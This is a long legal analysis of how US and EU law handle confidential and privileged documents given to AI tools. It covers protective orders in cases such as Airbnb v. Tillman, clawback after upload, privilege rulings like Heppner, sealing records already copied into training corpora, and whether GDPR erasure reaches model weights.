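Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, over trademarks. The protective order was based on the Kansas form, which by then included an optional paragraph on AI. That paragraph requires a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool to ensure that it can delete the information at the end of the case, that no unauthorised person can see it, and that the tool runs in a secure environment. The parties had agreed to a stricter version, under which anyone who intended to submit such material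 first had to certify each safeguard in writing.

Tillman gave no certificate. He kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let Codex, an OpenAI agent, work in the folder through his ChatGPT account. "Nothing has been uploaded," he told Airbnb's lawyers, though he admitted that AI had examined an expert's report. At a hearing in September, Wieland told him that she could only read the order as treating this as submission.

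The technology supports her. An agent like Codex can run on a user's computer, but the language model behind it usually runs on the provider's servers, so the text of a file must be sent there for the model to review it. Tillman never dragged a file into a chat window, but the provider still received the contents. The risk is greater than with an ordinary chatbot, because a person who gives an agent access to a whole folder may not know which files it reads.

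Tillman also said that he could erase his own folder and saved outputs, but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Few customers could, because they cannot inspect the provider's backups. Tillman said that he had used at least a Business-level account throughout, so the problem is not confined to free chatbots. OpenAI states that even business users' deleted files may remain in its backups for up to 30 more days, or longer for security or legal reasons.

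This complicates the advice lawyers have drawn from the earlier rulings. Berman and Copeland (2026), in *Can 'Non-Confidential' Discovery Materials be Uploaded?*, take *Jeffries* to require a closed tool, partly because a party can claw back or delete what it uploads to one. A closed tool improves the chances of that, but the party still depends on what the provider tells it. If the Kansas clause requires personal knowledge that every copy will disappear, hardly anyone can honestly sign the certificate. The Colorado clause is easier to satisfy because it requires proof of what the provider has promised, which a customer has.

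Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, made him move the files out of his tools' reach by set dates in December, and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. Her measures limit further use but cannot retrieve what Codex had already sent to the provider. Either side could still object to her order before the district judge.

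### Cost, self-represented litigants and free speech

The restrictions cost money, and some objections to them are stronger than others. In *Jeffries*, the residents said they would have to pay more to analyse documents without open tools. Mitchell replied that they had offered no figures, that they knew class actions were expensive when they sued, and that the rule applied equally to both sides. The missing figures were a fair reason to reject the argument. Equal treatment is a weaker reason, because the rule costs a company little if its law firm already pays for secure AI.

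In three of the four main cases, one side had no lawyer. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her clause would, for now, rule out most or all mainstream AI tools that are free or cheap. Accounts that meet its conditions may be available only to organisations or cost more than one person could pay. But she would not ignore the risk to the documents. She noted that Morgan could still use AI for work that did not involve confidential information, such as legal research, and warned both sides against marking too much as confidential.

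That warning matters because a company that stamps every page "confidential" can now deprive an opponent of the cheap AI they rely on. Morgan had already filed a motion accusing V2X of withholding an insurance policy to make him accept limits on AI. The judge struck the motion because Morgan had not followed her procedure for discovery disputes, and V2X produced the policy before the hearing.

A self-represented person might reasonably ask why a temporary ChatGPT chat is not good enough. OpenAI says that it does not train on these chats and may keep them for up to 30 days, about as long as Anthropic normally keeps a business customer's prompts. The main difference is that a business gets a firmer promise, in a contract it can show to the court, while a consumer relies on a setting that is easy to forget and terms that the provider may revise. For one document in a short case, that difference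 may not justify the price of a business contract.

The residents in *Jeffries* also argued that limits on non-confidential documents violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Mitchell relied on *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that allows a protective order if it rests on good cause, covers only pretrial civil discovery, and leaves people free to publish the same information if they got it elsewhere. She also rejected their complaint that this was an "umbrella" order, one that treats all discovery as protected without review, because the parties would still decide document by document what to mark confidential.

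Her answer on free speech was strong because the companies conceded that the residents could still post non-confidential documents online, give them to journalists or attach them to court filings. The same concession weakens the companies' argument about risk, because any AI developer that collects web pages can train on a document posted online, and the person who posted it has no account setting to prevent that. European privacy law may also restrict the posting. Mitchell answered that public AI tools gather information in one place and on a new scale, but that argument is unconvincing for a single document.

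The argument is more convincing when there are thousands of documents. The residents might publish a few pages that helped their case, but they would want an AI tool to read everything, including files that no person on either side had yet looked at closely. A privileged memo that someone produced by mistake is most likely to be among those files.

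## Can privileged material be clawed back after it has gone into an AI tool?

The boiler company can demand the memo back because it is privileged, even if nobody stamped it confidential. Parts of that demand work just as well after the memo has gone into a chatbot, but the company may not be able to get the copies back.

Two protections could apply to the memo. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes, drafts and estimates of what a case is worth. Neither protects the underlying facts, so if the customer's lawyer learned of the design fault from a complaint file or another witness, the lawyer can still question the engineer about it.

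Disclosing protected material can end its protection, which lawyers call waiver. Borden (2026), in *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery*, writes that privilege is much easier to lose than work-product protection. Almost any voluntary disclosure to an outsider can waive privilege. A party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it substantially more likely that an adversary will get it.

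### What the rules require

Clawback starts with a notice. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the company tells the customer's lawyer which document it claims and why. After that he must

- promptly return, sequester (lock away) or destroy the memo and any copies he has,
- not use or disclose it until the parties or the judge settle the claim, and
- take reasonable steps to retrieve it if he passed it on before the notice arrived.

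If he disputes the claim, he can give the memo to the judge under seal and ask for a decision.

Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether the company lost its privilege by producing the memo. The University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* gives the rule's current text. Under part (b), producing the memo in a federal case does not waive privilege if the production was inadvertent, the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes, and it promptly took reasonable steps to correct this one. Part (b) does not require the company to get the memo back, so the company can satisfy it even if a developer has already trained a model on the memo.

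Part (d) can spare the company from having to prove that it was careful. A federal judge may order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege, and the order also holds in every other federal or state proceeding. An agreement between the two sides binds only them, unless the judge makes it part of an order. If other customers sue over the same boilers, an agreement alone would not stop them from arguing that the company gave up its privilege in the first case.

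Clawback has three separable parts: a ruling that privilege is not waived, a bar on using the material, and the retrieval of copies. Training an AI model on the material can prevent only the retrieval. The companies in *Jeffries* were therefore right about retrieval at most when they called clawback from an open tool "practically impossible".

The company's opponent disclosed the memo by uploading it. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* describes waiver as generally depending on whether the privilege holder exposed the material on purpose or without appropriate care. The company neither uploaded the memo nor agreed to the upload, so the upload alone should not waive its privilege. What the company does after learning of the upload could still weaken its claim.

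### The memo's timeline

Suppose the company produces the memo by mistake on 2 March. On 9 March the customer's lawyer uploads it to a consumer chatbot with the training setting on, and pastes the chatbot's summary into his list of questions for the engineer.

If notice arrives on 16 March, before training, reasonable steps take little effort. The lawyer can delete the chat and any separately saved file, switch off the training setting, and ask the provider in writing about any copies it has unlinked from his account. He also has to get the summary back from anyone he sent it to and remove the memo's contents from his questions. Before deleting anything, he should write down the product, account type, settings and dates, because the chat may be the only record of what he uploaded.

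A lawyer who wants to contest the privilege claim may prefer to sequester the memo, but a copy left in his chatbot account could still be used to train a model. He would do better to keep one copy offline for the judge and delete the one online.

If the notice arrives on 1 June, after a training run that included the chat, the same steps still deal with the logs. The lawyer can also ask the provider to remove the memo from the dataset before any later run and to confirm whether the last run used it. The provider may refuse, since Rule 26(b)(5)(B) binds only the parties to the case. The lawyer can do nothing about the weights. A judge is very unlikely to decide that "reasonable steps" include paying a developer to retrain a commercial model over one memo.

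The company could try to subpoena the provider. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, in which the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything in a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT account. The judge quashed the subpoena. A request limited to whether the provider trained on one named file would probably stand a better chance because it would not expose anyone's legal strategy.

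If notice arrives on 1 November, after the provider has released the new model, the chat may still be in the lawyer's account, so it is still worth deleting. He could also ask the provider to block the released model from producing the memo's text, or to test whether the model reproduces it. But he would have to send the provider the text again for either, which could spread it further than the model would.

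By then the lawyer has had the summary for almost eight months. He may have built an argument on it or questioned the engineer. The company has probably lost more through what people learned from the memo than through anything in the weights.

Rule 502(b) requires prompt action, so a company that noticed its mistake in April and waited until November could waive the privilege even if no developer ever trained on the memo.

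The company cannot ask for retrieval unless it knows about the upload. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, decided in June 2026, a Texas Business Court judge ordered a litigant to identify every discovery document he had shared with ChatGPT, as Lee and colleagues report. The same order in the boiler case would reveal the upload but not what the lawyer asked the chatbot. Courts are reluctant to make lawyers hand over their prompts. Borden cites *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in California treated lawyers' prompts as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind.

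Expert witnesses may have to disclose more. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If the customer's expert had put the memo into such a prompt, a complete record could expose a breach of the use bar that the company would otherwise never notice.

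### When the holder uses the AI tool

Now suppose that one of the boiler company's managers had pasted the memo into a chatbot before the lawsuit. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) would not help, because the company produced nothing to anyone. Rule 502(b) would not help either, because it covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The company would have to show that using the chatbot did not waive the memo's privilege. If it failed, the memo would no longer be privileged, and the company could not claw it back from the customer either.

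Judge Rakoff gave the strictest answer so far in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to write reports on his defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 of the documents when they searched his home, and Rakoff ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied to them.

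On privilege, Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' inputs and Claude's answers, train on both, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He also found that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, though he considered that a closer question. He added that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

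A footnote is more relevant to the memo. Heppner's lawyers suggested that he had typed information they had given him into Claude. Rakoff replied that even if the information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by sharing it with any other third party.

Rakoff rejected the work product claim for different reasons. Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them, so the protection never applied. Rakoff therefore did not have to decide whether using Claude would have waived it.

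Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, did address that question, a week before Rakoff's written opinion. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the defendants wanted all documents and information about her use of AI tools. Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, refused to order this. He held that work-product protection is waived only by disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and that chatbots are "tools, not persons". He agreed that treating their use as a waiver would destroy the protection wherever people draft with modern software.

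This ruling is weaker authority than its influence suggests. Patti had already rejected most of the defendants' motion because they filed it after discovery closed, so his view on AI was an alternative ground. He did not decide whether using a chatbot ends attorney-client privilege, so his ruling does not contradict Rakoff's footnote.

In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell followed Patti and gave fuller reasons. The federal rule on work product protects material prepared by or for a party, and its drafters widened it in 1970 to cover more than lawyers' own work. She compared chatbots with email, which also passes through companies that can read it, and thought it "highly unlikely" that an adversary would get the chats without legal process.

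The other half of her order barred both sides from putting confidential documents into the same mainstream tools. The two halves are consistent because work product loses its protection only if an adversary is likely to get it, while a protective order prohibits disclosing the other side's documents to almost anyone.

Three later rulings extended the disagreement to state courts.

| Case, all 2026 | Who used the AI tool | Did that person have a lawyer? | Work product protected? |
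|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | Criminal defendant | Yes, but acted alone | No |
| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| *Morgan*, federal court, Colorado | Plaintiff | No | Yes, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate*, Texas Business Court | A party to a business dispute | Yes, but acted alone | Yes, except pages that were not real work product |
| *Assini*, New York trial court | Defendant | No | Yes |
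| *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, Massachusetts | A party's romantic partner | No lawyer directed the use | No |

In June, Lee and colleagues called *Heppner* the only outlier. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) has since reported that the judge in *Shealy* followed *Heppner*. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* attributes the earlier split to whether the users represented themselves. That explanation fits *Warner* and *Morgan* but not *Tate*, in which the user had lawyers and still won.

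ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes the *Tate* result to the word "party" in the Texas rule, calls that wording an outlier, and predicts that a claim of protection on the same facts would fail in federal court. That prediction seems too confident. The federal civil rule also protects material prepared by or for a party, so a federal judge in a civil case who followed the text could easily side with *Tate*. But Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and another federal judge might agree with him. According to Borden, no federal appeals court had settled the question by the end of July.

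*Heppner* remains the main ruling on privilege, as opposed to work product. Critics cited by the New York City Bar Association say that Rakoff should have first asked whether the information was already privileged, and then whether using the software waived that privilege. They add that lawyers use email and cloud storage without losing privilege, even though the providers reserve similar rights over what customers store. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, and the New York City association concedes that a chatbot differs from storage because its purpose is to engage with what users write.

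The critics' argument is stronger against the footnote than against the rest of the ruling. Heppner's reports were not communications with a lawyer, regardless of what the privacy policy allowed. But his lawyers' advice was privileged before he typed it in, and a policy that openly discloses training and subpoenas is weak evidence that he meant to waive the privilege.

### Should the odds of memorization count?

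None of the three federal rulings addressed how likely a model was to reproduce what the user typed. The New York City Bar Association points out that nobody briefed Rakoff on that question. Its report distinguishes the provider's logs, which can hold the full text, from the trained weights, which are unlikely to hold a unique passage in a form another user could retrieve. The report relies partly on the paper *Misunderstanding Memorization*, which argues that privileged information from one user appears at most once in any training dataset "by definition".

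The experiments on single copies mostly support the conclusion, but the definition is wrong because a person with a long lawsuit may paste the same memo into a new chat every week, and colleagues may do the same. Repetition makes a model much more likely to memorize the text.

Waiver of work-product protection depends on how likely the disclosure makes it that an adversary will get the material. An adversary could get an uploaded memo from the logs, through a subpoena or a leak, or from the model's weights, by extraction. After one ordinary upload, extraction adds almost nothing to the risk, so weighing that risk supports *Warner* and *Morgan*.

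Whether privileged material can be clawed back depends on the test courts apply. If Rakoff's footnote is right, the waiver is complete when the provider receives the text, regardless of what the model does later. If courts instead ask who can realistically read the text, as the New York association prefers, a low chance of extracting it from the model helps the user. The provider's logs would still matter more, since staff may review them and courts may order the provider to hand them over. The association goes too far when it proposes to discard the whole idea of meaningful disclosure through a query, because a provider that keeps the log has a readable copy.

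Judges should not estimate in each case the chance that other users could obtain an uploaded document, because extraction tests on commercial chatbots are too inconclusive. It would be simpler to presume that one upload does not make a document available to others, with exceptions for text submitted many times, short distinctive strings such as passwords, and models fine-tuned on a small collection of documents.

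Such a presumption would help the boiler company keep its privilege, but it would not help the company recover the memo.

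## What does sealing a court record achieve once the record has been copied?

So far the boiler company's memo has passed only between the two sides and a chatbot provider. Suppose the customer's lawyer now attaches it to a brief, and the brief appears on the court's public docket, the online list of everything filed in a case, where anybody can download it. The company can ask the judge to seal the memo, which means the court keeps it but no longer shows it to the public.

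Expungement is a similar remedy for criminal records, in which officials destroy the record of an arrest or conviction or hide it from the public, depending on the state. Hsu (2026) reports in *This lawyer believes in second chances. Now AI is providing a boost* that tens of millions of Americans have criminal records that can keep them out of jobs, and that an AI app is helping eligible people clear theirs at a pace not seen before. After an expungement, any copies that other people made earlier no longer match the official record.

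### The presumption that court records are public

US courts presume that the public may see their records. In *Gambale v. Deutsche Bank AG* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described openness as a check on incompetence, perjury and fraud. The presumption is strongest for papers that bear directly on a judge's decision. A document filed to win or defeat summary judgment, a ruling that decides claims without a trial, should stay sealed only for "the most compelling reasons". Documents that the parties exchange in discovery but never file carry no such presumption, so a judge can cover them with a protective order for good cause alone.

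The memo therefore loses much of its protection when the lawyer files it. Privilege gives the company a strong reason for sealing the memo, but the company has to state that reason. Deutsche Bank lost part of its appeal because it argued only that the judge no longer had jurisdiction and never explained why the papers should stay secret.

The timing of a request to seal can matter more than the reason for it. If the lawyer files the memo under seal, the court never posts it, and the seal covers nearly every copy outside the parties' offices. If the company asks for a seal three months after the memo is filed publicly, the court closes its own copy but has no list of the others.

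### What courts could not take back before AI

Virginia Gambale, a former managing director, sued the bank for sex discrimination and settled in 2003 on confidential terms. The trial judge asked the lawyers for the amount at a conference, then referred to a "multi-million dollar settlement" in a published order unsealing several documents. The appeals judges called that reference a serious abuse of discretion, but the order was already on Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial legal databases, and a newspaper had repeated the reference. The judges wrote that they had no power "to make what has thus become public private again".

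They did keep the conference transcript under seal unless someone first removed the confidential information, including the exact amount. The public knew that the bank had paid millions but not how many. So a late seal can still protect details that have not come out. If a judge's opinion has described the boiler's design fault but not the lawyer's estimate of the case's value, the company still benefits from sealing the memo.

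In the Zyprexa litigation, a court tried to collect copies that had already been distributed. Eli Lilly, the maker of the antipsychotic Zyprexa, faced about 30,000 injury claims and had produced millions of documents, many of them under a protective order. According to the Eastern District of New York's *In Re Zyprexa Injunction* (2007), David Egilman, an expert for the patients, signed that order and then arranged for James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, to subpoena the documents in an unrelated case. Lilly knew about one subpoena and prepared to object, but nobody told it about a second one with an earlier deadline. In December 2006 Gottstein burned the files onto DVDs and sent them out within days. He later testified that he wanted to distribute them in a way that would "make it impossible to get them back".

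He partly succeeded. Nine of the 15 people he had given DVDs had returned or given up their copies by the time Judge Jack Weinstein ruled in February 2007. But the *New York Times* had already published articles based on the documents, and a patients' rights group had emailed its members a download link on Christmas Day, counting on the courts being closed. Weinstein ordered Egilman, Gottstein and six others to return the documents and stop spreading them. He refused to bind any website, because silencing five sites out of millions would barely reduce the harm to Lilly and would restrict speech. The documents were also on servers abroad, including in Sweden, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge's order preventing posting documents challenged*. Courthouse News' *Lawyer Barred From Releasing Zyprexa Info* reports that the Second Circuit later upheld the order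 against Gottstein.

Weinstein could order people outside the lawsuit to return documents because they had obtained them through a breach of the court's own process. A court has much less power over someone who copied a record while it was public. In 2020 a federal court in New York tried to use such power to help a woman who said that online traces of her dismissed discrimination suit were hurting her search for work. *Victory For Public Access To Court Documents* (Carver, 2020) describes the order from the side of Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free online archive of court records. The judge told the archive to take down the whole docket, Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo to drop the case from their results, and a law firm to delete a blog post about it. According to Free Law Project's *Letter from FLP re Removal Order*, the order also covered "any other materials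 discussing" the case.

The order did not name Westlaw or Lexis, so their paying customers could have kept reading the records after everyone else had lost access. CourtListener also held dozens of references to the case in other records, and Carver asked whether someone would have to edit those too. Free Law Project argued that it had obtained the records lawfully, was not a party to the case and had been given no chance to be heard. In December the judge unsealed the case, holding that general worries about reputation and job prospects could not override the public's right of access.

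Litigants still try to seal records that have already been copied. *Attempt to Seal Court Filing* recounts how Meta asked a court to seal a filing and order members of the public to destroy their copies, then withdrew the request soon after opponents submitted a brief. *Gambale* mentions one exception, in which the Colorado Supreme Court barred news organisations from publishing material they had received by accident about an alleged rape victim.

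Courts can freely remove opinions only from their own websites. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, describes a Michigan man who persuaded a court to take down an opinion about his drunk-driving case. Google Scholar removed its copy as a courtesy, but Westlaw kept one. The post argues that ordering private sites to remove a formerly public opinion would be unconstitutional.

### From the docket to the weights

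A court record can pass through several parties, all acting lawfully, before it reaches a model. The court posts the record on its own website or on PACER, the federal courts' online filing system, and CourtListener collects it. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes services that let others take CourtListener's data as bulk files, through an API, or as a constantly updated copy of the whole database. Someone then turns the data into a training corpus, and a developer trains a model on it.

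Several public corpora contain court records. The Harvard-led Caselaw Access Project released nearly 7 million US decisions without restrictions on 1 March 2024, according to LawSites' *The Caselaw Access Project* (2024). A cleaned-up version is on Hugging Face (*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, 2025). Harvard's data end in 2018, and the non-profit Free Law Project planned to scan 2.5 million pages of later volumes by the autumn (Price, *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*, 2026). In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues combined the Harvard collection with 900,000 cases from CourtListener and much non-legal text. They then trained two models with 7 billion weights each on text from the corpus and published the models.

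Those collections consist of judges' decisions, which would contain the memo only if a judge quoted it. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes a corpus more relevant to the boiler company's problem, because it includes CourtListener's opinions and also filings from 2018 onwards, among them briefs and exhibits. The memo became an exhibit when the lawyer attached it to his brief. Henderson and colleagues also trained a model on the corpus and published its weights.

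The contents of the large commercial models are harder to determine. Free Law Project displays OpenAI's logo among the organisations it works with, but that does not show that OpenAI trains on the archive. Developers also collect ordinary web pages, and sites such as FindLaw and Leagle post opinions openly, so the same opinion may enter a training set several times in different layouts, which the usual duplicate filters can miss. Repetition increases memorization more than any other factor, so a published opinion is more likely to be recoverable from a model than a memo uploaded once to a chatbot. An obscure exhibit is probably no more likely to be recoverable than the memo.

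A chatbot can also reach court records without training on them. Google Cloud (2026) announced that its Gemini product for lawyers can look things up in CourtListener directly. If CourtListener removes a sealed document, the chatbot can no longer fetch it from there, but a model that trained on the document beforehand may still be able to reproduce it without a lookup.

### What the archives do about later seals

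Under its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, Free Law Project does not remove public documents without a court order. If someone requests it, the organisation will ask search engines not to list a page, but the document stays in place. After an expungement or redaction order, it generally replaces names with initials or black boxes and adds a note at the top explaining the change.

Free Law Project's staff follow *Sealing or redacting a document on CourtListener* to remove sealed filings. Someone has to alert them first, because, as Free Law Project explains, PACER holds about two billion documents, any of them can become sealed at any time, and the only way to check is one by one. Staff then check that the order comes from the same court as the document, or that the document has disappeared from PACER. If so, they delete the file from CourtListener's storage and from the Internet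 Archive, along with the text and other data they had taken from it. Free Law Project may decline to remove newsworthy items, where removal "may serve little point".

When the archive deletes a record, copies elsewhere are not automatically deleted. A customer with the continuously updated database should receive the change, but a researcher who downloaded a bulk file last year keeps the old version. Henderson and colleagues ask people to have the record removed at its source and then notify the team, which can update the corpus to match. This sensibly leaves the decision with the court, but the affected person has to pursue removal at every stage. Updating the corpus also does not change a model already trained on it.

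Redacting a court record leaves text that could serve as a prompt. If CourtListener replaces a man's name with initials in an opinion about his expunged conviction, a model that memorized the original might still fill in his name when prompted with the rest of the text.

### Expunged convictions and background checks

Companies that sell background checks have long faced a simpler version of this problem. A company buys a court's criminal records in bulk, then keeps reporting a conviction to employers after the court expunges it because the company has not updated its copy. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the company to follow reasonable procedures to make each report as accurate as possible, but not to find every copy of the record. If the person disputes an entry, the company must normally investigate within 30 days and delete what it cannot verify.

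This duty works because it applies to the report. An old file on the company's backup disk does the person little harm as long as nobody uses it. The duty also works because the company can look a person up by name, compare the entry with the court's current records and correct it.

A language model lacks that entry. It also cannot update itself, so it may repeat a conviction as it stood when someone collected the training text. The Act covers businesses that assemble information about people to supply reports for decisions such as hiring, and the developer of a general chatbot would argue that it is not such a business. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant could therefore learn about an expunged conviction with none of the safeguards that apply to an ordinary background check.

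A filter could block answers that reveal expunged records, but it would need a list of the people who have them, and a leak of that list would be more damaging than any single old court opinion. Blocking all questions about private individuals' criminal histories would avoid the need for a list, but it would also block some legitimate questions.

Newspapers and crime websites have no similar duty. MN CRIME (2026), which publishes summaries of Minnesota court records, tells readers that an expungement order applies to government records and does not require third parties to delete theirs. This is a publisher's view of its own obligations, but it fits US rulings on lawfully published records. Germany, by contrast, seals almost all criminal records automatically after a set time, and Henderson and colleagues cite fines there for publicising a person's criminal history after expungement.

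### A seal against a model

No court appears to have ruled on a sealed record inside a trained model, but the earlier cases suggest that an order against the developer would be hard to get. A developer that collected the memo from a public docket would be in much the same position as Free Law Project in 2020, a non-party that obtained the record lawfully. If the developer had collected a leaked document instead, the company seeking the order could cite *Zyprexa*. But Weinstein spared the websites in that case after asking how much an order would reduce the harm, and that reasoning would count against the company. If a model saw an exhibit once and can hardly reproduce it, removing its influence would reduce the harm very little, while the leaked file itself might still be easy to find online. The case for an order would be stronger if the model readily recited the document, and the judge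 would then have to decide whether free speech protects the developer as it protects an archive.

A seal still binds the parties and the court's staff after the memo has been copied. If the archives have also removed the memo, the seal keeps it out of future collections, including the next model's training data. Sealing also removes from public view the official copy that a rival could use to check a chatbot's answer, such as a figure for what the case is worth.

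Sealing a record can hurt the person it is meant to protect. In a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a lawyer complained that a search turned up an opinion about his client but not the later order dismissing the case, which left a misleading impression. If a court seals the whole file while an AI model still associates the client's name with the accusation, the public can no longer look up the dismissal.

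The safest course is to hold a disputed document back while the judge decides. In *Gambale*, a magistrate judge had the disputed exhibits filed under seal until the trial judge could rule. When the trial judge ordered them unsealed, he delayed the release for nearly two weeks so that the bank could appeal, and the appeals court could still consider whether to keep them secret. But he immediately published the order mentioning the settlement, the only disclosure the appeals court could not undo.

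## Does the right to erasure reach a model's weights?

Like the boiler company, the engineer named in the memo wants it back. If she lives in the European Union, Article 17 of the GDPR lets her ask any controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase the data it holds about her. She doesn't need to sue, and the controller normally has a month to answer.

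The engineer does need a ground for erasure. According to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, people can demand erasure if they withdraw their consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or if they object and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Nobody asked for her consent before the customer's lawyer uploaded the memo, so she has none to withdraw. She could object, or argue that the chatbot provider never had a legal basis for training on what other people wrote about her.

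Under the exceptions listed in *Article 17 right to erasure*, a controller may keep data that it needs for legal claims, legal compliance, public health, or freedom of expression, or for research and archives that erasure would damage. The exception for legal claims would probably let lawyers keep the memo while the case runs. None of the exceptions is based on the cost of erasure, which is most of the problem for AI models.

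A controller can find and delete the memo in its logs and training datasets much as it would in any database. It is harder to tell whether the right to erasure applies to the weights, because Article 17 covers only personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain no personal data, Article 17 does not require the engineer to erase anything from them.

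### The Hamburg argument

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) took that position in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts from how a model handles text. The software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns that in some contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority considers this a fact about the German language that reveals nothing about a woman called Mia Müller.

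It then compared these fragments with things that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a person or to something a person owns. A library card number, for example, is personal data for anyone who can access the library's database, but a fragment like "ller" does not point to anyone.

The authority knew that researchers had extracted names and addresses from models. It replied that the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and take no disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the training data to check whether an answer is real or invented. Getting past a model's safeguards might also break German criminal law. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200, but HmbBfDI objected that this covered only 25 million queries, not the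 researchers' time or the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text.

If the argument is right, a company that merely stores a language model is not processing personal data, and a company may use a model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. It would also mean that the engineer can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Denmark's regulator had said much the same in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

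The argument about fragments would apply to any text, and the extraction experiments go against it. Llama 3.1 70B also received *Harry Potter* in fragments, and it could still reproduce the novel. A novel is not information about a person, but the *Hubble* models also learned details about people whom the researchers had invented. Those details must be information about individuals rather than general patterns of the language, whatever the size of the pieces the models received.

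The argument about effort has also weakened since 2024. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a novel from a commercial chatbot for a few dollars, without bypassing any safeguards. A woman who wants to know whether a model outputs her phone number doesn't need nine terabytes of training text, because she already knows the number.

The Hamburg authority's conclusion is probably correct in practice for an engineer named in one memo that appeared once in the training data. The experiments on single copies found little, an attacker often cannot tell a real answer from an invented one, and a plausible answer does not prove that the weights contained the information. The conclusion is wrong for people whose details appear many times in the data.

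The authority may no longer hold this view. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that the authority expressly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on AI models, stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

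### The European regulators' test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, it concluded that they must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous (EDPB, 2024). It reasoned that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights as mathematical objects, which differ from the original text but may still yield it. The GDPR applies to any model that is not anonymous.

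A model counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests for every person whose data was used to train it. The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both tests cover the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never pass.

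The outcome can depend on who has access to the model. A regulator may demand less testing of a law firm's internal model than of published weights, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways. The controller bears the burden of proof, and a regulator can find a breach solely because the controller's documents don't let it confirm that effective measures were taken. The EDPB also warns that withstanding well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. This fits what happened when researchers tried a new method on unlearned models.

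Almost every general chatbot would fail these tests if a regulator applied them literally. Asked when a head of government was born, a chatbot can give the right date, which very likely came from its training data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, offers a narrower reading. On that view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorized because they appeared often, and retrieving them requires the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application.

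Under the opinion, a developer's model can fall within the GDPR because of data about someone else, such as a birthday. But Article 17 gives the engineer a right only over data about herself, so she still needs some reason to think that the weights contain any.

### What a developer has to do about a request

France's regulator, the CNIL, first published guidance on whether the right to erasure reaches a model's weights in 2025. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction along chains of AI companies, discusses the guidance in detail. The CNIL tells developers to examine the model itself, because finding a text in the training data does not show that the model memorized it. A model can also produce statements about a person that no training text contained.

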